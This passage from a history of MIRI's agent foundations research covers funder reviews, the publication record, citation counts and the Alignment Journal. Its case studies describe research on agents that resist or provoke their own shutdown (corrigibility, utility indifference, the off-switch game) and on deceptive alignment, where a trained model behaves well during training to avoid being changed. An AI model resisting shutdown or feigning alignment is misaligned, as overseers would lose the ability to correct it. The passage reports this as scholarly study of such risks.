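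The reviewer's estimate largely explains the low number, since if only about 20 people could have started the project, few could have built on it. The reviewer added that universities could train a few more such people each year, but mostly steer students towards more fashionable topics.

Progress was also slow on the follow-up project, which the Future of Life Institute funded and Kumar led. Soares reported in September 2016 that the work had run into many practical problems and that HOL itself needed further development.

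### MIRI's predictions and reply

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict them. He gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers' verdicts, and warned that he hadn't thought hard about them:

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Probably correct, but of limited interest |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Easy to derive, with gaps in the proofs |
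| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed opinions |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% | 65% | 10% | High praise |

Soares was right about the two preprints, and he foresaw the complaint that "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored standard simplifications. He said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer questioned the proofs. He also underestimated the ITP paper. He gave the grain of truth paper at least a 40% chance of a good verdict, but Open Philanthropy did not send it out for review.

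Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that MIRI's research should not be judged by its difficulty. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to be simple, and thought a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would dismiss them as obvious. Where MIRI's current solutions looked hard, he thought the researchers were still confused. Some good ideas do look obvious in hindsight, but his argument makes the reviews hard to learn from, because it implies that experts would be unimpressed whether or not MIRI was making progress. Open Philanthropy noted this implication but found no compelling alternative to asking experts.

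In its public reply, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Its main defence was that the two preprints had led directly to logical induction, a more significant result that the outside reviewers had not seen. Soares agreed that neither preprint was especially compelling alone. He was interested in them together because one method respected logical relations, the other learned from patterns, and the simple ways of doing each were incompatible. He also argued that a nonprofit should work on such problems partly because they are "an awkward fit for academia".

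### The grants

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Because of its doubts about the research, it gave $500,000 for one year, roughly a quarter of MIRI's budget and the largest grant MIRI had received. Open Philanthropy staff thought they could have justified any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had written in depth about aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and the advisers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. Staff thought a grant would bring more people and a wider range of approaches into a neglected field, and they wanted to compensate MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. They also thought they might have misjudged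 the research, since few people were clearly qualified to assess it, and that logical induction or MIRI's new work on machine learning might turn out better. Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page that MIRI would probably need to make a stronger case within two years to keep its funding.

Later grants were larger. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy announced $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)*. It wrote there that in 2016 it had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach and had found the technical quality hard to evaluate. Staff had also worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement because they had made few others in the field, a concern that lessens as a funder makes more grants.

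Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* added $2,652,500 over two years, bringing the total for the three grants to about $6.9 million. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support was responsible for this grant. Open Philanthropy saw much the same basic advantages and drawbacks in it as in the earlier grants. The amount of money is therefore a poor guide to what the reviewers thought of the papers.

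### Dewey's assessment in 2017

Dewey published his own view in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing mathematical models of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced AI system whose workings they could not describe well enough to trust. But he knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to design or repair a real AI system. He thought MIRI's line of research had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if it matured and hardly anyone did other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason from human examples.

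He also counted the fact that so few AI researchers championed the research as evidence against it. He thought MIRI's distance from academia and unusual writing style probably could not explain this. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and some had praised the ITP paper, which suggested that they were judging the work itself.

He reached the opposite conclusion about decision theory. A very small number of philosophers who had examined MIRI's work seriously had persuaded him that it was an important advance. Few professional philosophers supported it, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. *The Journal of Philosophy* published "Cheating Death in Damascus" three years later. His opinion, which he based mainly on private conversations that nobody else can check, shows that a theory with few public supporters can still impress some experts.

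### Should a funder count refereed papers?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of MIRI's donors discussed their giving, critics argued that funders should take MIRI's thin publication record seriously. Most donors can't judge a proof in mathematical logic, but they can check whether a paper passed peer review. One critic compared MIRI with academic groups that published far more on much smaller grants, and found no refereed conference papers on MIRI's list for 2017. The critic either made that count before the short paper on logical induction came out or missed it.

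Another critic was troubled by Soares's replies. MIRI knew that outsiders doubted its technical quality, but still submitted papers that it did not expect to impress them. If even specialists were unlikely to appreciate the work, donors would have little to rely on except trust in MIRI. This critic did not consider the $500,000 grant much of an endorsement, since Open Philanthropy had given $5.5 million to a new AI safety centre at Berkeley.

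MIRI's side answered that academic papers were useful for building relationships with researchers but were not its main aim, and that a draft like Kosoy's could advance the research without being ready for a journal. MIRI had also offered a paper written for publication, on the grain of truth problem, but Open Philanthropy had left it out. One participant at first disagreed with the review, then reread it and realised that the comparison with a graduate student applied only to the papers under review. Another said, as a rough benchmark, that Norwegian computer scientists produced between half a paper and one paper per person per year, and thought that MIRI's refereed technical output was about the same. At that rate, MIRI's eight refereed agent foundations papers from 2015 to 2017 would be normal for a team of three to five people.

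The reviews give the critics some support. Only one of the four written papers had already been peer-reviewed, and it was the only one that an outside expert clearly praised. But four papers is a small sample, and Kosoy's draft, which divided the reviewers, later became a journal article. Peer review also could not have settled what mattered most to Open Philanthropy, which was whether the work would make AI safer. The conference's referees had accepted the ITP paper as a contribution to theorem proving, and the advisers who admired it still doubted that it would help with safety.

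## Preprints and workshop papers

Fifteen of the 52 agent foundations items on MIRI's list are workshop papers or preprints, and they include some of the programme's best-known ideas. This section discusses five of them, along with a 2019 preprint not included in that count. No database has yielded a dated citation count for any of the six, so the evidence about their readers comes from examples of works that cite them, not a complete list.

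### Corrigibility

"Corrigibility", a 2015 workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, is about designing an agent that shuts down when its operators press a button and does not try to cause or prevent the press.

If an agent gets a reward of 100 for finishing its task and 0 for shutting down, it would give up as much as 100 in reward to keep people away from its shutdown button. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 120, the agent has an incentive to provoke them into pressing the button. A reward of exactly 100 leaves it indifferent. This method is called utility indifference, and it has a serious gap, because an indifferent agent has no reason to use resources to keep the button working or to build a shutdown button into other machines it makes. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of their proposals met all their requirements.

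Several later papers took up the problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues cited the workshop paper in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which appeared at IJCAI, a leading AI conference. In their model, a robot is unsure what its operator wants. If the operator reaches for the switch, the robot treats this as evidence that continuing would be a mistake, so it has its own reason to allow the shutdown. In a 2018 conference paper on incorrigibility, one of the borderline items in the count, Carey replied that this safeguard can fail if the robot starts with a wrong model of the operator.

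In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), the independent researcher Koen Holtman tried to close the gap in the original design. He described a safety layer that gives the agent an incentive to protect the parts that keep it corrigible, and tested it in a simulator. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt defined a variant of corrigibility and analysed earlier algorithms for achieving it. Their paper appeared at UAI, which had also published the work on safely interruptible agents. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), published in Philosophical Studies, Elliott Thornley proved that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

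All five works address the problem directly, but most come from people close to AI safety. Hadfield-Menell's co-authors included the founder of a Berkeley centre for AI safety, Carey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Everitt was at Google DeepMind, and Thornley was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Riedel and Deibel counted all four institutions as safety organisations. Thornley's citation is a doubtful case because the Oxford institute studied much besides AI. Holtman's is the clearest citation from outside AI safety.

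Citations of "Corrigibility" are hard to count in full. The paper exists as a 2014 report and a 2015 workshop paper, so a database may hold two records of it. A search for the title also returns later papers about the concept.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor presented "Quantilizers" at a workshop of the 2016 AAAI conference. Taylor was concerned that a machine searching for the highest-scoring action may find one that scores well only because the designers' measure is faulty. A quantilizer instead starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q (for example, the top 1%).

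Picking this way makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster once in a million times, a 1% quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 times. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance what the disaster would be. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. The guarantee weakens when the agent makes a series of choices, because the factors multiply. After two choices at 1%, the risk could be 10,000 times the ordinary one.

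Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) adapted quantilization in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, an IJCAI paper about agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. Because the highest observed reward may well be an error, they analysed an agent that picks at random among states with high rewards. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), itself a workshop paper, tested the method in three simulated tasks with faulty rewards, where it beat the alternatives. Three of the five people who wrote the IJCAI paper worked at DeepMind, so whether its citation comes from inside the field depends on how one classifies the company.

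"Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment", a 2026 manuscript, recommends quantilizers in its abstract as a way to limit how hard an AI system optimises. The idea is still current among AI safety theorists ten years after it was presented at a workshop.

### Embedded agency and Cartesian frames

"Embedded Agency", a 2019 preprint by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys open problems and proves no new theorems. It centers on the contrast between a person playing a video game and a person living in the world. The player is outside the game, acts on it only through the controls, and has a brain the game cannot damage. Standard models of rational agents treat the agent like the player. A real agent is made of the same material as its surroundings, is much smaller than they are, and can change itself.

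Demski and Garrabrant sorted the resulting difficulties into four groups. Three of them, on decisions, world-models and trust in successors, match problems in the 2014 agenda. The fourth, which they called subsystem alignment, covers how an agent can keep its parts from pursuing goals that conflict with those of the whole.

As a survey of unsolved problems, "Embedded Agency" gives later researchers little to extend, so most of its citations are likely to be background mentions. The term "embedded" was also already in use. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" at the 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence, and researchers writing about embedded agents could cite that paper instead.

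"Cartesian Frames" (2021), by Garrabrant, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, offers a mathematical language for one of these difficulties, namely where to draw the line between an agent and its environment. A frame is a table. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the world that results. Here is a frame for somebody who can check the weather before leaving home:

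| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always take an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never take one | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take one only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take one only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The agent controls a fact if one of its options makes the fact true in every column and another makes it false in every column. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It observes a fact if, for any two options, it has a third that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. Here it observes whether it rains. If the table had only the first two rows, the agent could not observe whether it rains, because neither option would depend on the weather.

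No agent can both control and observe the same fact. Suppose an agent could both control and observe whether it rains. It would have one option that ensures rain and another that prevents it. Because it observes whether it rains, it would also have a third option, which acts like the second if it rains and like the first if it doesn't. If the agent took that option, it would rain exactly when it did not rain, which is impossible.

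Category theorists already knew these tables as Chu spaces, and Herrmann and Lopez-Wild came from philosophy of science, so the paper might have found readers in both fields. No citation from either field has been confirmed. Lopez-Wild later co-wrote the 2026 paper on Putnam's programme, a related subject. Much of the early discussion of Cartesian frames took place on LessWrong, where Garrabrant introduced the idea in a series of posts in 2020, so a citation count would not include it.

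### Inferring time order from probabilities

Garrabrant's "Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets" (2021) addresses when data alone can show which of two things came first, a question that statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have studied for decades. Judea Pearl and others built methods on causal graphs that can sometimes answer it, but the researcher has to start with a list of variables. Garrabrant's method also uses variables that are not on that list.

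Two biased coins, A and B, each land heads 90% of the time, and C records whether their results differ. In logic, C is called the exclusive-or of A and B.

| Coin A | Coin B | C: do they differ? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | No | 81% |
| Heads | Tails | Yes | 9% |
| Tails | Heads | Yes | 9% |
| Tails | Tails | No | 1% |

Suppose an observer sees only A and C. They are correlated, since C is "no" 90% of the time when A is heads and 10% of the time when A is tails. A graph with just these two variables cannot show which came first, because an arrow from A to C fits the data as well as an arrow from C to A, and so does a hidden common cause.

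Garrabrant starts by assuming that the possible outcomes are built from independent basic factors, as a point on a map is built from a longitude and a latitude. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's and is smaller. The order of A and C then follows in four steps:

1. The observer defines a new variable, D, which is heads when A is heads and C is "no", or when A is tails and C is "yes". This reconstructs the unseen coin B.
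2. D is independent of A. Each is heads 90% of the time, and both are heads 81% of the time, which is 0.9 × 0.9. If this is no coincidence, the histories of A and D have no factor in common.
3. Anyone who knows C and D can work out A, so every factor in A's history must be in the history of C or of D. None is in D's, so all of them are in C's. By the same argument, D's whole history is in C's too.
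4. C's history therefore contains all of A's, plus at least one factor from D's that A's history lacks. So A came before C.

If the observer had listed B as a third variable, Pearl's methods would have given the same answer. A and B are independent but become correlated once C is known, which is the standard sign that both cause C.

The bias of the coins matters because if both were fair, A, B and C would be pairwise independent. The observer could then argue equally well that C came before A, so at least one of the independences must be a coincidence, and the observer cannot tell which from the data. The assumption that independences are not coincidences resembles the faithfulness condition for causal graphs, and anyone who distrusts that condition has the same reason to distrust this one. The method also cannot order a variable and an exact copy of it, however much later the copy is made,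 because the two have the same history.

Researchers in causal inference do not appear to have taken up the method. Its known continuation, the 2024 preprint on factored space models, is a self-citation because Garrabrant co-wrote it.

Some practical obstacles are clear. The 2021 paper deals with exact probabilities and finite sets of outcomes, while working statisticians have limited samples and often continuous measurements. The number of variables an observer could define also grows very fast with the number of outcomes. Four outcomes can be grouped in 15 ways, and the eight outcomes of three yes-or-no questions in 4,140 ways. Low visibility may also have played a part, since MIRI's list gives the preprint's subject class as artificial intelligence, while statisticians who work on causal inference often post under statistics.

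### A borderline case: "Risks from Learned Optimization"

Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant released "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" in June 2019. They pointed out that training is a search for a program that scores well, and that the program it finds may itself search for ways to achieve some goal. They called such a program a mesa-optimizer. Its goal may differ from the one the designers used for scoring. Similarly, biological evolution selected for having descendants, but people often pursue pleasure or comfort and use contraception. In the worst case, which Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment, a program with a different goal would behave well during training so that nobody changes it, then pursue its own goal.

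The counting rule excludes the paper because its main subject is trained machine-learning systems. There is still a good case for counting it as agent foundations, since Garrabrant co-wrote it, it reports no experiments, and it develops the problem of subsystem alignment from "Embedded Agency". Including it would raise the total from 52 items to 53 and the number of preprints from ten to eleven, while the share of archival papers would stay at 23%.

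It could make a much larger difference to a citation total, because its readers include people who train neural networks, a far bigger group than those who study idealised agents. Langosco, Koch and colleagues cited it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It was still skilled at the game but pursued a goal its designers had not intended. The co-authors included Orseau and researchers in academic machine learning.

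*Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) borrows the term "mesa-optimization" and presents evidence that some language-model-like networks learn to run a small optimisation procedure on the text they are reading. These mesa-optimizers improve predictions and have no goals in the world that could conflict with anyone's. The paper is an outside citation that adopts the concept but not the argument about risk.

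Riedel and Deibel noticed the same problem in their database. Papers on the edge of their subject had wider audiences and could dominate the list of most-cited papers, so the list depended heavily on where they drew the boundary. A total for agent foundations should therefore appear both with and without "Risks from Learned Optimization".

### MIRI's private research and the end of its team

In November 2018, seven months before that preprint appeared, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private. Staff would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety. MIRI's leaders wanted to put research ahead of explaining it to others. They thought a better understanding of intelligence might also help people build more capable AI, and so develop dangerous systems sooner. They also wanted researchers to be free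 to follow an idea without first asking whether it would be safe to share.

The policy cannot explain the whole decline in agent foundations papers, because the yearly number had already halved in 2017 and Soares did not announce the policy until late 2018. MIRI began moving effort to new, unpublished lines of research in 2017, which fits the timing better. The policy also did not keep all the older programme private. "Embedded Agency", "Cartesian Frames" and the paper on factored sets all appeared after it, so secrecy does not explain why these three have no refereed version.

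MIRI reported in December 2020 that the private research it had started in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. A MIRI employee, speaking personally in a later discussion with donors, described a big research project of 2020 and 2021 as the right bet but said it produced "(essentially) nothing". If that is right, MIRI may not have a large store of important unpublished results.

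The same employee called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and thought many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The citing works fit this claim for corrigibility and learned optimisation but support it much less for the two 2021 papers.

In January 2024 MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of research, because its leaders had come to think that governments would have to stop the most dangerous AI development. After the Agent Foundations team left that June, no institution was responsible for turning the team's preprints into journal articles, so the people who wrote them had to decide whether to do it.

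### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal offers a new way to get such work reviewed. In a post about its planned policies, its founders argued that workshops have "poor quality filters" and give researchers no formal publication to help their careers. They also thought preprints and forum posts seldom get deep expert review unless they are very popular. The managing editors are MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who compiled the 2020 database with Deibel.

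A submission must already be public as a preprint. The journal shows it on its website while it is under review, and any researcher can volunteer to review it. Reviewers stay anonymous during the process, but the founders planned to publish their names by default once the journal accepts a paper. One reviewer then writes a summary for readers that covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Authors need not endorse it, but they can withdraw the paper if they find the summary unacceptable and the editor finds no compromise.

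The journal also pays its reviewers. One proposed scale started at $100 plus $20 a page, and doubled that for an excellent review. It added $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the summary. An adequate review of a 20-page paper in three weeks would earn $600, and an excellent one in two weeks, with the summary, $1,500. The founders had tried a simpler scheme for the proceedings of their 2025 conference, which cost about $850 a paper. Such payments might help with reviewing work as long as the "Logical Induction" preprint. The founders admitted that payment could look untrustworthy to other academics, and that some government employees and foreign students could not accept it.

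The Alignment Journal includes agent foundations in its scope and requires each paper to make a claim that would still matter if any particular AI model or dataset disappeared. Reviewers judge whether a paper is correct, whether it advances the understanding of intelligent systems, and whether it is "the most valuable thing to read now" for at least some alignment researchers.

"Cartesian Frames" and the paper on factored sets contain definitions and proofs and have never appeared in an archival outlet, so they seem eligible under the journal's rules. "Corrigibility" and "Quantilizers" would need substantial new results, because the journal requires them in expanded workshop papers. "Embedded Agency" might not reach the reviewers, since editors reject surveys that lack deep synthesis and agenda essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

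It is less clear how the journal will treat philosophy. In the comments on MacKinlay and Riedel's *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), a reader asked whether very speculative philosophy would be in scope. One of the organisers replied that this was "a big question" and invited people to compile examples of suitable papers. The reader suggested Yudkowsky's 2010 MIRI working paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory.

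Acceptance by the journal will be good evidence that a proof is correct, but weaker evidence that scholars outside the field find it interesting. AI safety funders pay for the journal, and its senior editors include Kosoy. Others on its two boards, such as Hadfield-Menell, Christiano, Hutter and Aaronson, appear earlier in this history as authors, advisers or commentators. However, the founders want to recruit many reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and the editors also include a theoretical neuroscientist and a Stanford specialist in reinforcement learning.

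The Alignment Journal had not yet announced any accepted papers when it opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026. Its homepage that day showed four invited manuscripts under review. Of these, "General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity" is the closest to agent foundations. It extends a theorem that any sufficiently capable general agent must contain a model of its surroundings, which an outsider could partly reconstruct by questioning the agent. The new proof drops the earlier proof's assumptions that the agent never acts at random and sees everything relevant.

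Another manuscript proves under what conditions a panel of AI reviewers, each possibly misaligned, can safely approve another agent's actions. It might also qualify, since it concerns how people can keep an agent under control. "Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment" is a borderline case, like the preprint on Goodhart's law. The fourth manuscript is a critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The first manuscript had found one of the two reviewers it needed, the survey two of three, and the other two manuscripts none.

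## What the citation counts show and do not show

The main papers in the case studies cannot easily be compared by citation count, because their counts do not all come from the same database on the same day. Only three of the seven papers in the table below have a count with a date and a known source, and each of those counts comes from a different website.

### The cases side by side

| Paper | Venue | First release to publication | Citation count | Known citers from outside | Main use |
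|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safely Interruptible Agents" | UAI, 2016 | Under a year | Not found | At least 1 of 3 | Extension |
| "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" | UAI, 2016 | Preprint came after the conference | Not found | None of 2 confirmed | Extension and correction |
| "Logical Induction" | Preprint, 2016; short version at TARK, 2017 | Under a year for the short version | 35 in May 2026, database unknown | None of 3 confirmed | Background |
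| Bounded Löb theorem | Journal of Symbolic Logic, 2019 | 3.1 years | 3 on the journal's page, 18 April 2024 | Probably 1 of 3 | Extension |
| "Cheating Death in Damascus" | The Journal of Philosophy, 2020 | About 3 years | 13 on PhilArchive, 17 November 2025 | 5 to 8 of 13 | Probably background |
| "Functional Decision Theory" | Preprint, 2017 | Not published | Not found | 1 known, unclassified | Dispute |
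| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | ITP, 2015 | Under a year | 10 on SciSpace, 9 June 2026 | Probably 4 of 5 | Unclear |

The figure for the bounded Löb theorem comes from an April 2024 copy of the journal's web page for Critch's article, which shows "Cited by 3". The copy from August 2025 shows no number. The page doesn't name a database, but Cambridge University Press generally takes these figures from Crossref. Two of the three citing works known by name appeared in 2026, so at least two of the three counted in April 2024 remain unidentified.

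Except for "Cheating Death in Damascus", the figures for outside citers cover only the citing works that searches found. They probably overstate how closely people engage with the results, because a paper that discusses a theorem for several pages is easier to find than one that mentions it in a footnote.

The conference papers were published quickly, while both journal articles took about three years. The arXiv version of the grain of truth paper by Leike and colleagues is dated 16 September 2016, nearly three months after the conference, so calling it a preprint is a little misleading.

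Outside citers are easiest to find for the papers that joined an existing discussion. Philosophers had argued about Newcomb's problem for decades, and software engineers already used proof-checking programs like HOL4. The papers about reasoners that computers cannot run exactly, or can run only very slowly, have no confirmed outside citers.

The most cited papers are not necessarily the most used. "Cheating Death in Damascus" has the largest checkable count, but most of the papers that cite it probably mention it only in passing. The paper on the bounded Löb theorem has the smallest, yet one paper that cites it proved a version of the theorem in Lean and used that to settle a question that had been open since 2022.

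### Does a prestigious venue bring more citations?

When MIRI announced that The Journal of Philosophy had accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus", it mentioned that the journal had once placed second in a vote on the quality of philosophy journals. The paper has the highest of the three dated citation counts, which fits the idea that prestige attracts citations.

"Cheating Death in Damascus" has averaged about 2.4 citations a year since publication, the HOL paper 0.9 and the Löb article 0.6. Prestige alone would put the last two the other way round, because the Journal of Symbolic Logic is much better known than a conference on theorem proving. But SciSpace and Cambridge may count very different sets of citing works, and a difference of 0.3 a year could easily disappear if both figures came from one database.

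The two UAI papers are a better test because they appeared at the same venue in the same year. People outside the programme took up one within a year and largely ignored the other, so something besides the venue must matter.

The paper on Solomonoff induction with reflective oracles cites the preprints of both oracle papers, although each has a refereed version. An author who cared mainly about the venue's prestige would have cited the conference proceedings. People in this field seem to find papers on arXiv and cite the copy they read, though a refereed version may still reassure some of them that the work is sound.

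Research on citation gives another reason to expect a weak link. DORA's *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* came out of a meeting of journal editors and publishers in December 2012. It recommends against using journal-based measures to judge individual articles or to decide whom to hire, promote or fund. The best known of these measures is the journal impact factor, roughly the average number of citations that a journal's articles from the previous two years receive in a year. It was created to help librarians choose subscriptions. One problem DORA lists is that citations within a journal are highly skewed. A few articles receive most of them, so the journal's average is a poor guide to any one article.

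### Adjusting for the field

Citation rates also vary by subject. The Leiden Manifesto (Hicks, Wouters et al., 2015), a set of ten principles for using research metrics, gives impact factors of about 3 for the top journals in mathematics and about 30 for those in cell biology. It recommends ranking a paper by percentile within its field, such as the top 1%, 10% or 20%.

"Cheating Death in Damascus" has 13 citations, and whether that is low depends on the comparison. It is less than half the average of 28 that the Emerging Technology Observatory reports for AI safety articles, but the article is philosophy, and philosophers are a smaller audience.

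A fairer comparison uses counts from the same database on the same day. PhilArchive lists the works that cite the article and shows how often other people have cited each one. Four of these works are journal articles dated 2020 or 2021, so they are nearly as old as the article.

| Article | Journal and year | Citations on PhilArchive |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating Death in Damascus" | The Journal of Philosophy, 2020 | 13 |
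| "Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists" | Philosophical Quarterly, 2021 | 4 |
| "The Evidentialist's Wager" | The Journal of Philosophy, 2021 | 3 |
| "Act Consequentialism without Free Rides" | Philosophical Perspectives, 2020 | 1 |
| "The consequentialist problem with prepunishment" | Thought, 2021 | 1 |

"Cheating Death in Damascus" has 13 citations, nearly six times the average of 2.25 for the other four articles. It owes some of that lead to having been available as a preprint since 2017. Two of the 13 citing works date from before the journal published it, and two more share an author with it. Without those four, it would have 9 citations, still more than double the highest count among the others.

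These numbers also illustrate why Hicks and Wouters preferred percentiles to averages. The leading article pulls the average for all five up to 4.4, above each of the other four, while the median is 3. A percentile depends only on rank order, so one highly cited paper cannot distort it in this way.

Five articles are too few for a percentile, though, and the other four are not a fair sample. They are on the list because they cite "Cheating Death in Damascus", so they probably deal with related questions, and only one comes from the same journal, a year later. A fair comparison would include every article in The Journal of Philosophy's 2020 volume, with citations counted on PhilArchive on one day. Without those counts, we can say only that the article has done well among these few.

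Even the full volume would be an imperfect standard, because the journal publishes on all of philosophy and an article on decision theory has different potential citers from one on aesthetics. Agent foundations is even harder to classify. Hicks and Wouters described a group of European historians in a psychology department who received a low rating in a national assessment because they wrote books instead of articles in journals that the Web of Science indexed. Logicians who work on AI safety face a similar risk if an assessor compares them with machine-learning researchers.

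Adjusting for field does not always make a paper's citation count look better. If the top mathematics journals average about 3 citations per article per year, the Löb article's 0.6 is low even for mathematics. Logic probably has lower citation rates than mathematics as a whole, and Cambridge's figure may miss many citations, so the gap is likely smaller than it looks.

### Several records for one paper

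Garrabrant and colleagues revised their long preprint, "Logical Induction", four times between September 2016 and December 2020. The revisions don't affect the count, because arXiv keeps all five versions under one identifier. But their short TARK paper has a separate arXiv record, with its own title and its own links to Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. A notice for a Cambridge reading group's session on their theorem points to a third text, an abridged version on MIRI's website. Anyone who learned the theorem at that session could reasonably have cited any of the three.

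Authors sometimes direct citations away from the published versions of their own papers. Critch noted in *Selected papers* that the Journal of Symbolic Logic had accepted the work on Löb's theorem, but the reference given there for readers to copy is for the 2016 preprint. Citations that use that reference would probably not add to the count on the journal's page.

Adding up the citation counts of a result's separate records does not solve the problem, because careful authors cite more than one version. Two papers from 2014, a preprint and a workshop paper, describe the FairBot program. Critch's journal article and two of the four later papers on open-source games cite both, while the other two cite only the preprint. The preprint therefore has five known citations and the workshop paper has three, but these eight citations come from only five works. A correct count requires combining the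 lists of citing works and counting each work once.

### One author with two names, and two authors with one

Databases have similar problems with author names. On 9 June 2026, SciSpace had separate entries for Benja Fallenstein, with 9 papers and 93 citations, and Benya Fallenstein, with 4 papers and 56 citations. Both entries are for the same person, who has published under both spellings. The grain of truth paper by Leike and colleagues uses "Benya", and the 2015 paper on reflective variants of Solomonoff induction uses "Benja".

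If no paper appears in both entries, the true total is 149, which would place Fallenstein above Jessica Taylor, who has 135, instead of well below her. The two h-indexes can't be added in the same way. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each. SciSpace gives the Benja entry an h-index of 6 and the Benya entry 3, so the combined h-index could be anything from 6 to 9, depending on how the citations are spread across the papers.

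Author pages can also include papers by someone else with the same name. dblp's page for Jessica Taylor lists the MIRI papers beside a 2021 paper on historical tours for people wearing augmented-reality headsets, which is almost certainly by another Jessica Taylor.

The citation totals for Andrew Critch differ by far more than these errors would explain. Rankless' *Andrew Critch*, a profile that uses OpenAlex data, listed 63 citations for 11 papers on 7 June 2026, and SciSpace listed 291 for 34 papers two days later. Much of the gap must come from coverage, since SciSpace lists three times as many papers. Hicks and Wouters reported the same kind of difference among computer scientists, some of whom had an h-index of around 10 in the Web of Science and 20 to 30 in Google Scholar.

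Rankless warns that OpenAlex has incomplete records and can confuse one author with another. Critch's profile contains at least one mistake, listing *SHILAP Revista de lepidopterología*, a Spanish journal about butterflies and moths, among the places where his work has appeared. The Leiden Manifesto recommends letting researchers check the data used to assess them, and Critch could easily have caught this error.

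Even a correct citation total for an author would not be a total for agent foundations, because it can include work on other subjects. Rankless attributes 28 of Critch's 63 citations to management science and operations research, where a theorem about provability is unlikely to be cited. The earliest journal article that dblp lists for Scott Garrabrant is about counting linear extensions, the ways of arranging partly ordered items in a single sequence. This is a combinatorics problem with no connection to AI safety.

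### Why authors cite

Sociologists of science have long disagreed about what a citation means. Some think authors cite to acknowledge an intellectual debt. Others think they cite to persuade, by showing that respected people support a claim. Authors also add references because a referee asked for them or because earlier papers on the subject all had them. Hicks and Wouters noted this debate and recommended relying on several indicators instead of one.

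A paper's citation count includes citations that correct or criticize it, so a higher count does not necessarily show approval. The 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues corrects the grain of truth paper, and Duclaux and colleagues corrected an example in the 2022 paper on open-source games. *When to take one box, when to take two* disputes the preprint on functional decision theory, arguing that the theory gives the wrong advice. Each of the three adds one citation to the paper it corrects or criticizes.

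Subtracting these citations would be a mistake, though. Wyeth and colleagues corrected the 2016 result because they wanted to build on it, and three of the four might have worked on something else if they had thought it worthless. Serious criticism is usually better evidence of interest than a mention in a list.

Successful work can also lose citations to later work that builds on it. DORA asks authors to cite the paper that first reported a finding rather than a later review, but people often cite whatever explains the idea best. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cited the 2022 paper on open-source games, which restates the bounded Löb theorem, instead of the journal article that proved it.

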